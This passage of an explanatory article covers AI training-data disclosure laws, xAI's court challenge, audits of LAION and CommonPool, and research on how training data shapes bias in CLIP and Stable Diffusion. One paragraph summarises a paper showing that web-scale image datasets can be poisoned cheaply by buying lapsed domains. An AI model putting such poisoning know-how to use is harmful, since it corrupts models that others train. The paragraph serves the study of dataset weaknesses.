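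The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 missing. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The best marks go mainly to small or open developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss project Apertus. Bria, which makes image generators, gets a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Midjourney's image and video models get a D and a D+. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. This is a fair point about effort, but a company that trains only on licensed or open data also has less to fear from describing it. The grades measure how informative a summary is, and the lab cannot check whether a summary is true if the model's training data is unpublished.

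Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it does not intend to check whether particular works were in the training data.

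### The arguments against disclosure

Developers have two main objections to laws of this kind, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has raised both in court. The company, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California at the end of December 2025 (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

One objection is that the law destroys trade secrets. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI wrote that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company later added that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The objection has some merit, because any developer can download Common Crawl. An advantage in data therefore has to come from knowing which other sources are worth having, and how to filter and combine them.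 StepFun's unusually full description of its training data would be useful to a competitor for the same reasons it is useful to a researcher.

The objection is weaker against a law that asks only for a high-level summary. California's lawyers point out that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

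The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming trade secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. This misses part of xAI's point, because a selection of works and data can be valuable even if every item in it belongs to someone else.

The other objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Courts are more lenient about laws that require companies to state facts about their products, under a doctrine named after the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. xAI wants to limit that doctrine to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising,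 or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this limit would also call into question other AI laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and perhaps common financial and environmental disclosures. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues instead for a relaxed standard for any law that gives the public accurate information about commercial products.

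xAI maintains that the only interest California has put forward in requiring the summaries is "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not require developers to report on bias. California's two defences are also in tension, because vaguer summaries are less of a threat to trade secrets but harder to defend as useful. A five-paragraph summary like OpenAI's would not help a hospital or a school choose between two models, let alone explain a bias in one of them.

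The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the main case continues, and the duty to disclose remains in force until it rules.

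### What auditors found in LAION

Researchers have learned far more from collections that anyone can download. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) support the California law by arguing that the public found out about images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used dataset, only because outsiders could look inside it. The discovery followed two audits of LAION's collections.

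In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed words into a search page that returned the images whose CLIP embeddings best matched the query. Many innocuous words connected with women or with particular nationalities brought up pornography. They also found images of rape, and captions that contained racist slurs.

A search like this can prove that something is in a collection, but it can't measure how common it is. It shows only the best matches for the words the researcher thought of. The ranking also depends on CLIP's own associations. If CLIP associates a nationality with pornography, it will put pornographic images near the top even when most pictures of people from that country are harmless.

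Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured frequency in *Into the LAION's Den*. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which is about five times as large. A language model scored the text of each sampled pair for how likely it was to be hateful. The researchers then chose a threshold τ and computed the "hate content rate", the percentage of texts that scored above it:

$$\mathrm{HCR}(\tau)=100\cdot\frac{\text{number of texts with a score above }\tau}{\text{number of texts scored}}$$

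The share of captions that exceeded the threshold for hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. This is a relative increase in a small share. For example, if 300 in every 100,000 captions exceeded the threshold in the smaller collection, about 336 would in the larger one.

Birhane and colleagues attribute the increase to scale. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the increase itself, because the collections also differ in other ways. For example, LAION loosened its CLIP filter for the larger one, which let in pairs it would previously have rejected. The scores are also imperfect, since the language model learned to recognise hate in social media posts, which are written differently from captions. When the researchers used LAION's automatic estimates of sexual content to remove suspect pairs, some hateful text remained next to harmless pictures, because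 the estimates were based only on the images.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The third audit dealt with material that researchers may not look at. David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess, and described the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

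Thiel started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe. He had these checked with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. He then used embeddings to find other entries that closely resembled the matches, and classifiers to find images not yet in any database. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally examine such images, verified some of the results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

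These figures are best read as a minimum, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported, many links no longer worked, and Thiel did not check most of the collection. About one in 1.8 million of LAION-5B's entries is a suspected case. A person who checked a million entries at random would probably have found none, so finding this material took a targeted search.

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations had supplied lists of fingerprints, so LAION could check links and images against known abuse material without looking at it. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed in Thiel's report.

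When the new version came out, other people still had copies of the original, and models such as Stable Diffusion had already learned from parts of it. The cleaning relied on the same kind of databases as the search, so the new version may still contain abuse images that nobody had reported.

For unpublished collections, the public must rely on what the developer says. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters, fingerprint matching and classifiers. This does not confirm that the company used any of them on GPT-6 Astra's data, and outsiders cannot search that data as Thiel searched LAION-5B. Publishing LAION-5B allowed an outsider to find the problem in it, but also exposed LAION to blame that its more secretive competitors avoided, which gives developers a reason not to publish their data.

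### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool is another open collection, more than twice the size of LAION-5B. Researchers released its 12.8 billion image-text pairs in 2023 for DataComp, a competition to find the best way of filtering web data. They tried to protect people's privacy with software that detects and blurs faces.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this had worked. The researchers examined about 0.1% of the collection, using automatic tools to pick out likely cases and then checking them by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, along with more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs and cover letters, that they could link to real people through web searches. Some of the CVs mentioned a disability or the results of a background check. They estimated that the software had missed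 about 102 million faces in the whole collection.

The estimate for the whole collection is extrapolated from a sample, so it depends on how typical that sample was. The documents are firmer evidence, because the researchers confirmed them one at a time. But they could not confirm a blurred scan, or a CV whose owner had no trace online, so the count excludes such cases.

Most of these images were posted online, by the people in them or by others, before anyone trained large models on web data, so the people in them could not have agreed to that use. The audit does not show that any model memorised their documents, which would require testing the models.

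### Why an open collection resists inspection

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the datasets. At one second per pair, a person would need about 400 years to look through CommonPool. Software is faster, and Girrbach and colleagues (2025) have used it to label the people throughout LAION-400M. But someone has to specify what the software should look for, so it can't be used to search for associations that nobody has thought of. Thiel had fingerprints of known images, and Hong and colleagues knew what a passport looks like.

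Searching the captions takes less computation than searching the images, but it is less reliable. A scanned passport may have the caption "scan0012" or no meaningful caption, and a search for "passport" will miss it. Searching by embedding avoids this problem, but only for things that CLIP represents well, and CLIP was also used to help choose the images.

Broken links are a less obvious obstacle. LAION and CommonPool consist mainly of web addresses and text, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Over time these sites close, move their pictures or replace them. In *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023) checked 24 collections totalling more than 270 million addresses and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available. Someone who downloads LAION-5B today therefore gets a different set of images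 from the one Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded in 2022.

The missing images are unlikely to be a random selection. Websites tend to delete illegal, embarrassing or private pictures once someone complains, so an audit years later will probably underestimate how much of this material a model was trained on. The image at an address can also change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone can buy a lapsed web domain and put different images at the old addresses. The paper calculates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60.

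Dataset creators could avoid these problems by storing and distributing copies of the images, but those copies would include other people's copyrighted pictures, photos of their passports and, in LAION's case, images of child abuse.

Developers select from LAION-5B, mix it with other sources and replace captions, so even a perfect copy of it would not show what any particular model was trained on. To reconstruct a model's training data, an auditor would need the original collection, the developer's selection, the rewritten captions and the number of times the model trained on each item.

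### What the filters removed

A list of contents also omits whatever the developer threw away. Will Orr argued in October 2026 that this is the main weakness of disclosure laws. Orr writes that knowing what a dataset includes reveals little about why the developer included it, and that nobody can contest the reasons without knowing them. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, which the documentation later presents as an orderly process. For example, the leading companies do not explain how their crawlers prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that these priorities can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions.

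Orr's argument is about accountability, where it is strongest. For someone who wants to know what a model has learned, the items matter more than the reasons for choosing them, since two developers who chose the same items for different reasons would train the same model. But the selection rules also matter, because they can create patterns that are hard to notice in the finished collection when the evidence for them is in the items that were left out. LAION, for example, published only the pairs that had passed its CLIP filter.

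CommonPool's makers released their collection before the final filtering, so Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) could compare the data before and after filtering. In *Who's in and Who's out?* they studied a standard filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. They used automatic tools to estimate who was in the images, searched the captions for words that refer to particular groups, and recorded which websites the pairs came from. The filter removed data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than data related to other groups.

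Some of these groups were already rare in the unfiltered data, and the filter made them rarer still, which the researchers call exclusion amplification. Suppose a group appears in 2% of the pairs in a collection, and a filter keeps 20% of those pairs but 30% of all others. Of every 10,000 pairs, the filter keeps 40 of the group's 200 and 2,940 of the other 9,800. The group's share falls from 2% to about 1.3%, although no rule in the filter mentions the group.

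An earlier test by Birhane and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins in her orange flight suit, with the American flag behind her. CLIP matched it more closely with a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit than with one about an astronaut. The test used only one picture, and small changes in the wording could reverse the result. But a filter that relies on CLIP's matches will tend to discard accurate captions that contradict CLIP's associations and keep inaccurate ones that fit them.

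Hong, Agnew and colleagues inferred people's age and gender from their appearance and other identities from captions, so their groups are approximate. Their tools may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The comparison still shows the effect of filtering, which neither disclosure law would reveal. Even if a developer published every image and caption used to train its model, an auditor who found few older women among them would not know whether such pictures are rare on the web or whether the developer's filter had removed them.

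## How far the training data predicts what a model has learned

The argument that no complete account exists depends on the assumption that an auditor who read every item a model was trained on, and everything the filters removed, still would not know what the model had learned. Researchers can test this assumption on LAION-400M, because several models trained on it are public. They count how often two things appear together in the dataset and check whether the count predicts how strongly a model associates them.

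### Labelling 200 million people

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this for gender across the whole collection. Captions often leave out who is in a picture, so the team first had to label the pictures. In September 2022, they could still download 90.7% of the collection. An object detector drew about 277 million boxes around people. In a manual check of 200 of the images, 17.5% had either a box around something that was not a person or a person without a box. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels for such small figures did not reliably match people's judgements. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

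The researchers built their own classifier to label the boxes. Three vision-language models sorted 3 million sample boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team kept 100,000 boxes, and the three models agreed on nearly all of them. The team used most of these to fine-tune a SigLIP model, which then labelled the whole collection. They did the same for race and ethnicity with seven categories, starting from images whose captions contained words linked to each group.

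Two people checked the classifier's labels on 648 images. They never disagreed with it about whether someone was a man or a woman, though they sometimes found the gender unclear where the classifier had chosen one. Agreement on race and ethnicity was much lower. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the classifier and the people scored 0.64, and the two people scored only 0.65 with each other. The labels therefore record how someone looks to others, and they have no category for non-binary people.

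Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". Men, and people labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with these words more often than their overall numbers would predict. The search doesn't distinguish a suspect from a victim or a lawyer, so it shows which words appear near which people, not what the captions claim about them. A model trained to match images with captions gets no explanation of the difference either. The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people labelled as Middle Eastern, the highest share of any group.

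### Comparing the collection with the models

For the main comparison, Girrbach and colleagues used lists of social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each category they found every caption that contained the word, kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They dropped categories with fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 categories from their main list.

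For CLIP, they measured how much closer a category's text embedding was to images of women than to images of men. Write $\bar s_W(c)$ for the average cosine similarity between category *c* and a set of images of women, $\bar s_M(c)$ for the same average over images of men, and σ(*c*) for the standard deviation of the similarities over both sets together. The measure is then

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_W(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

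A positive value means that CLIP associates the category more with women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all categories on the same scale.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures work for "violinist". Suppose 1,000 captions contain the word, and 300 of their images show only women and 200 show only men. The other 500 images are excluded, so the share of women is 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%. Suppose also that CLIP's average similarity between "violinist" and the test images is 0.24 for women and 0.22 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The value of *d* is (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.04, or 0.5. The category is one point on a graph, at 60% on one axis and 0.5 on the other.

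The team used a different measure for Stable Diffusion because it produces pictures. They gave it prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 pictures per category that each showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, and calculated the share that showed women.

They fitted a straight line through the points for each model. For CLIP, the line's R² (explained below) was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women they used for the test, and was highest for photographs from LAION-400M. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. These versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so comparing them with LAION-400M assumes that people appear in similar ways in both collections. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who were not labelled as white.

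### What the line leaves out

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that direct co-occurrence linearly explains 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. It would be easy to take this to mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias, but R² measures something else:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (m_c-\hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c-\bar m)^2}$$

Here *m*<sub>c</sub> is the model's bias for category *c*, $\hat m_c$ is the value the line gives for *c*, and $\bar m$ is the model's average over all categories. R² is therefore the share of the variation *between categories* that the line accounts for.

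R² does not detect a bias that shifts every category equally. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three occupations, and 0%, 30% and 60% of the generated images. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though the generator shows 20 percentage points fewer women in every occupation. R² can also be 1 when a model exaggerates the imbalances in its training data, for example if the training images are 40%, 50% and 60% women and the generated ones are 10%, 50% and 90%.

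Stable Diffusion and CLIP both show signs of a real tilt towards men. Stable Diffusion still produced mostly men for many categories in which women outnumbered men in the collection. CLIP tended to place evenly balanced categories closer to men.

R² also gives little evidence about causes. Pictures of nurses contain uniforms and hospital wards as well as women, so the share of women may partly be a proxy for these other cues. The labels could also inflate the agreement. The classifier sometimes labeled a mostly hidden person's gender based on clothing, and if CLIP does the same, some of the match between data and model comes from this shared error.

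An R² of 0.64 would still leave an auditor with large errors when predicting a model's bias for a particular category. Her typical error would be √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of what it would be if she guessed the model's average every time. She would also need the fitted line, which Girrbach and colleagues calculated from the models' own scores. With only the training data, she could rank the categories, with a fair number of mistakes, but she would not know how biased the model was.

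The collection predicts CLIP's ranking of words less accurately within narrower groups. Of 59 crime words, all except "felony" leaned towards men in both the collection and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned in the collection was a poor guide to how strongly it leaned in CLIP. The same was true of 42 personality traits. An auditor who read the captions would have learned that CLIP associates crime with men, but not much about which crimes it associates with them most strongly.

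### Comparing models trained on different collections

Researchers can also study the influence of training data without reading it, by comparing many models to see which differences in training go with differences in bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) does this with 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measures bias with embedding association tests, which are modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. That test uses reaction times to measure how readily people connect, for example, flowers with pleasant words, while the version for models uses cosine similarities between embeddings.

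Each test needs four sets of words or images, for example flowers (*X*), insects (*Y*), pleasant things (*A*) and unpleasant things (*B*). For every flower or insect *w*, the researcher first calculates how much closer it is to the pleasant things than to the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the two groups:

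$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{stddev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

If *s* averages 0.05 for flowers and −0.03 for insects, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the effect size is 0.08 / 0.06, or about 1.3. Replacing flowers and insects with photographs or names of Black and white people turns this into a test of racial bias.

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on every model, covering race, gender, age, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the association went in the same direction as in people. In their analysis, the effect size depended significantly on which dataset a model was trained on, but not on architecture, number of parameters or dataset size. Models trained on DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select the pairs, had effect sizes 0.61 higher than models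 trained on Conceptual 12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for a person.

This is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but weaker evidence that carefully filtered data makes models more prejudiced, because the 0.61 average includes tests on flowers and weapons. On those two kinds of test, models with larger effect sizes also tended to be better at recognising and retrieving images, with overall correlations of 0.56 and 0.78. DFN may score higher partly because models trained on it recognise flowers and weapons better.

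Filtering looks much better in tests for spurious correlations. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models this way. One benchmark they used, UrbanCars, consists of images of cars pasted onto backgrounds that may not suit them, such as a pickup truck on a city street next to a traffic light. A model's score is its lowest accuracy across eight combinations of car, background and nearby object. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a further development of DFN, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

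Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, which goes too far because the makers of DFNDR-2B did more than filter it and the averages cover models of different designs. But their other results also suggest that training data matters. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score, while the amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the UrbanCars score.

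The findings on filtering are compatible, because a filter could weaken the link between pickups and the countryside while strengthening one between a group of people and unpleasant words. An auditor who knows only that a developer filtered its data carefully can't conclude that the model is less biased.

### Counts and proportions

Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate about how much the size of a collection matters. In the first, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept appears in the training data with how well models handle it. They counted 4,029 concepts in five collections. An image-text pair counted only if the caption contained the word and a tagging model found the concept in the picture. Across 34 models, performance followed roughly the same pattern:

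$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of examples})$$

If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a bird raises accuracy by ten percentage points, another ten points would take 90,000 more examples. This pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic data.

An auditor with access to the data could therefore guess reasonably well what a model recognises. The guess would be rougher for a single concept, because the published trend averages over many concepts of similar frequency. It would also depend on the model's size, since larger models lost less accuracy on rare concepts.

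*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) later extended the range to 100 billion pairs, ten times the largest collection reported until then. The increase from 10 billion made no significant difference on the usual benchmarks, most of which centre on Western countries, but it helped with rarer material. With the same amount of computing, one model's accuracy at identifying where photographs of household objects came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The models' associations between gender and occupation did not change.

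This may be because Wang and colleagues drew their smaller collections at random from the largest. Ten times as much data therefore contained about ten times as many pictures of a rare dish, but roughly the same ratio of men to women among pictures of nurses. If recognition depends on the number of examples and associations depend on proportions, adding more of the same data should improve recognition without changing the associations.

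The other 2024 study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The models chose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person", for portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts.

The effect of the larger collection depended on the model. The smaller ViT-B/32 chose "criminal" for 99% of the Black men when trained on LAION-400M and for 80% when trained on LAION-2B. For the larger ViT-L/14, the figure rose from 12% to 77%. Nobody could have predicted even the direction of the change from the data alone.

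Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels or wordings could reverse these results. One reason is that the procedure multiplies similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a similarity lead of 0.02 makes a label about seven times as likely as its rival. The large swings may therefore come from small changes in the embeddings. Later work has not found that larger collections consistently make models more biased. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of size, and Wang and colleagues found none for gender and occupation, although neither repeated the test with the "criminal" label.

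### What could explain the rest

A straight-line fit leaves about 30–40% of the variation in gender bias unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues tried more flexible curves, which raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

They think indirect co-occurrence is a more promising explanation. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that even if a collection showed equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model might associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other pictures. Such chains would be hard to find by counting, because the 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues studied form about 8 million pairs but about 11 billion groups of three.

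Training might also amplify an imbalance in the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for this in Stable Diffusion. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and *G* the percentage in the generated images, amplification is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

For engineers, *T* was 25 and *G* was 10, so *A* was 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average *A* over 62 occupations was 12.6 points.

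Most of this amplification came from comparing captions and prompts that were worded differently. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, the captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. The prompts for the generated images did not mention gender. When Seshadri and colleagues counted only training captions without gender words, the share of women among the engineers in the training data fell to 10%, the same as in the generated images. Average amplification fell to 8.7 points, and to 4.4 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used training captions as prompts, the amplification almost disappeared.

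Girrbach and colleagues counted captions with and without gender words together, so the same mismatch may account for some of the variation that their fitted line does not explain. The small average in Seshadri and colleagues' earlier study does not rule out a general tilt towards men, though, because they excluded occupations in which the majority gender changed between training and generation, where a tilt would be most obvious.

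A model's architecture can also affect what it learns, in ways that can't be predicted from the training data. Image encoders divide a picture into square patches, and when Sarridis and colleagues compared otherwise similar models, those with patches 32 pixels wide scored 6.8 percentage points lower on UrbanCars than those with patches 16 pixels wide. Larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average than smaller ones, but they scored higher in nearly half of the individual comparisons.

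Finally, some of the unexplained variation must come from the measurements. With the same collection and model, the R² for CLIP ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending only on the test photographs. The backgrounds of these photographs may be linked to gender. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) reports that CLIP's score on one measure of gender bias was 0.26 for ordinary photographs and 0.23 for synthetic ones that removed the link between gender and background. Such tests may therefore be at least partly measuring how the model responds to backgrounds rather than to people.

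### Retraining on altered data

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the data and train the model again. They could remove only the examples that pair women with nursing. If the association disappeared, that would show direct co-occurrence had caused it. Otherwise, they could remove likely indirect links as well. They would also need to train several models on the unaltered data, with different architectures and random starting points, to measure how much the association varies for reasons other than the data.

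Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs each. For some of the models, they first used an algorithm to remove about 10% of the data so that perceived gender and occupation were no longer correlated in the rest. These models associated the two less strongly. The effect grew the longer a model was trained on the balanced data, and it didn't matter whether that came early or late in training. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is much better evidence that the data caused the association than a correlation across categories.

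But much of the association remained. In one test, the researchers showed a SigLIP model a man and a woman and had it pick the one with a given occupation, such as nurse. They measured how much more often it picked one gender than the other, and recorded this gap for the occupation where it was widest. Balancing the data removed between 12% and 28% of the gap. It fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of face photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied pictures.

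These percentages can't be compared directly with the 60–70% from LAION-400M, because they concern the worst occupation rather than the differences among thousands of categories, and the models learned from different data. The balancing also relied on automatic labels, so some of the direct link may have remained. Still, the result shows that it is risky to assume from an R² of 0.64 that fixing the data would remove 64% of the bias.

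The team also tried to break indirect links between gender and occupation. They used a language model to suggest things that might connect the two, such as computers and briefcases, and removed the correlation between gender and these things as well. In their main comparison, this left more association between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone did. The researchers think the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The test therefore does not show how much indirect links matter, and the language model may also have suggested the wrong ones.

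Researchers could not run such an experiment on LAION-400M until the people in it had been labelled. They could now predict how a particular change to the collection would affect a model, then retrain the model to check. Girrbach and colleagues recommend rebalanced data particularly for studying race, for which the existing collection has too few examples to show a pattern. Each test would require training at least one new model on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, and researchers would have to suspect an association before they knew which pairs to change.

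## Finding hidden associations from a model's outputs

Researchers who suspect a particular association can test for it without seeing the training data, for example with an embedding association test. But they first have to name the two things that might be linked, so they can't use such a test to find a hidden association that nobody suspects.

Tests of outputs cover only the inputs that someone chose to try, which is the third premise of the argument that no complete account exists. Several methods are meant to get around this limit by having software propose the associations, and they find things that their users had not listed in advance. But most of this software consists of other models trained on web data, and those models have associations of their own.

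### Looking for patterns in mistakes

Earlier methods of this kind group a classifier's mistakes. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs may rely on chest drains, and so miss patients who do not have one yet. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, the model's average accuracy will not reveal the problem.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds such groups by clustering images according to their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Each cluster contains similar images on which the model makes similar mistakes. Because the embeddings come from a model like CLIP, Domino can also look for a phrase that describes the cluster. In tests on 1,235 cases where the researchers already knew the problem group, Domino found it in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

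A model that has learned to recognise butterflies by the flowers around them will fail on butterflies without flowers, and may mistake other animals among flowers for butterflies. To find such associations, *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) cuts images into regions, clusters similar regions, and checks which clusters contribute to wrong answers. On 654 models with known spurious correlations, an average of 61.8% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 21.2% for random choice and 17.1% for Domino, which was designed to group whole images. RaVL's figure rose to 91.1% for the strongest correlations, so it is more likely to miss weak ones.

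Both methods need correctly labeled images to identify mistakes. But many uses of contrastive models have no correct answers. If someone searches a photo library for "good person", there is no correct set of results, so there are no errors to cluster.

### How SPELUNKA works

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking, without labels, whether the images that a model ranks highest for a query differ from the rest of the collection in ways the query does not specify.

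The auditor chooses a set of images, such as 2,000 photographs of faces, and a query, such as "good". A captioning model, BLIP, describes each image. A language model, Llama 3.1, then extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, using at most two words for each. From a caption about a man in glasses and a suit, it extracted terms including "glasses", "suit", "standing" and "blurry background". Software merges terms with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television", and drops those that appear fewer than ten times. The researchers call the remaining terms entities.

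The audited model has played no part so far. It now scores every image against the query, and the program takes the images with the highest scores. For each entity *e* it calculates

$$\Delta(e)=\text{share of top images with } e-\text{share of all images with } e$$

If the captions mention smiling for 30% of all the photographs and 50% of the top ones, Δ is 20 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the program draws 1,000 new samples from the images, with replacement, and recalculates Δ for each, a method called bootstrapping. The researchers report an entity if the resulting 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and usually only if Δ is at least 5 points in either direction.

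For the query "good", a contrastive model called AIMv2 favoured photographs of smiling people in the FairFace collection. The query "person" fits every photograph in the collection, yet Asian women's share of the top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the whole collection. The difference was 16.9 points for Asian men and 12.3 points for smiling people. Nobody had told the program that found these associations to look for them. It measures only frequency, so a person still has to decide which findings matter. A preference for smiling faces may be harmless in a search for holiday pictures but not in software that sorts portraits of job applicants.

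### What SPELUNKA's results measure

Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" query on UTKFace, another collection of photographs of people. Fifteen entity-model pairs met their criteria on FairFace and could be compared on UTKFace. In 14 of them, Δ had the same sign on both datasets. The exception was a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which ranked smiling people lower on FairFace and slightly higher on UTKFace.

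If the signs were random, 14 or more matches out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 attempts. But the combinations are not independent, because seven of them involve AIMv2. Some of the shifts also became much smaller. For example, one CLIP model's preference for shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the associations than for their size.

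The researchers also report an average AUROC of 0.93 over six queries. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The positive examples here were the images in CLIP's top 5% for a query such as "jewelry", and the classifier ranked images using only their similarity to 16 of the entities that SPELUNKA had found. The 0.93 measures how well those entities predict CLIP's ranking. It does not measure what share of CLIP's hidden associations the method found, or what share of its findings are real.

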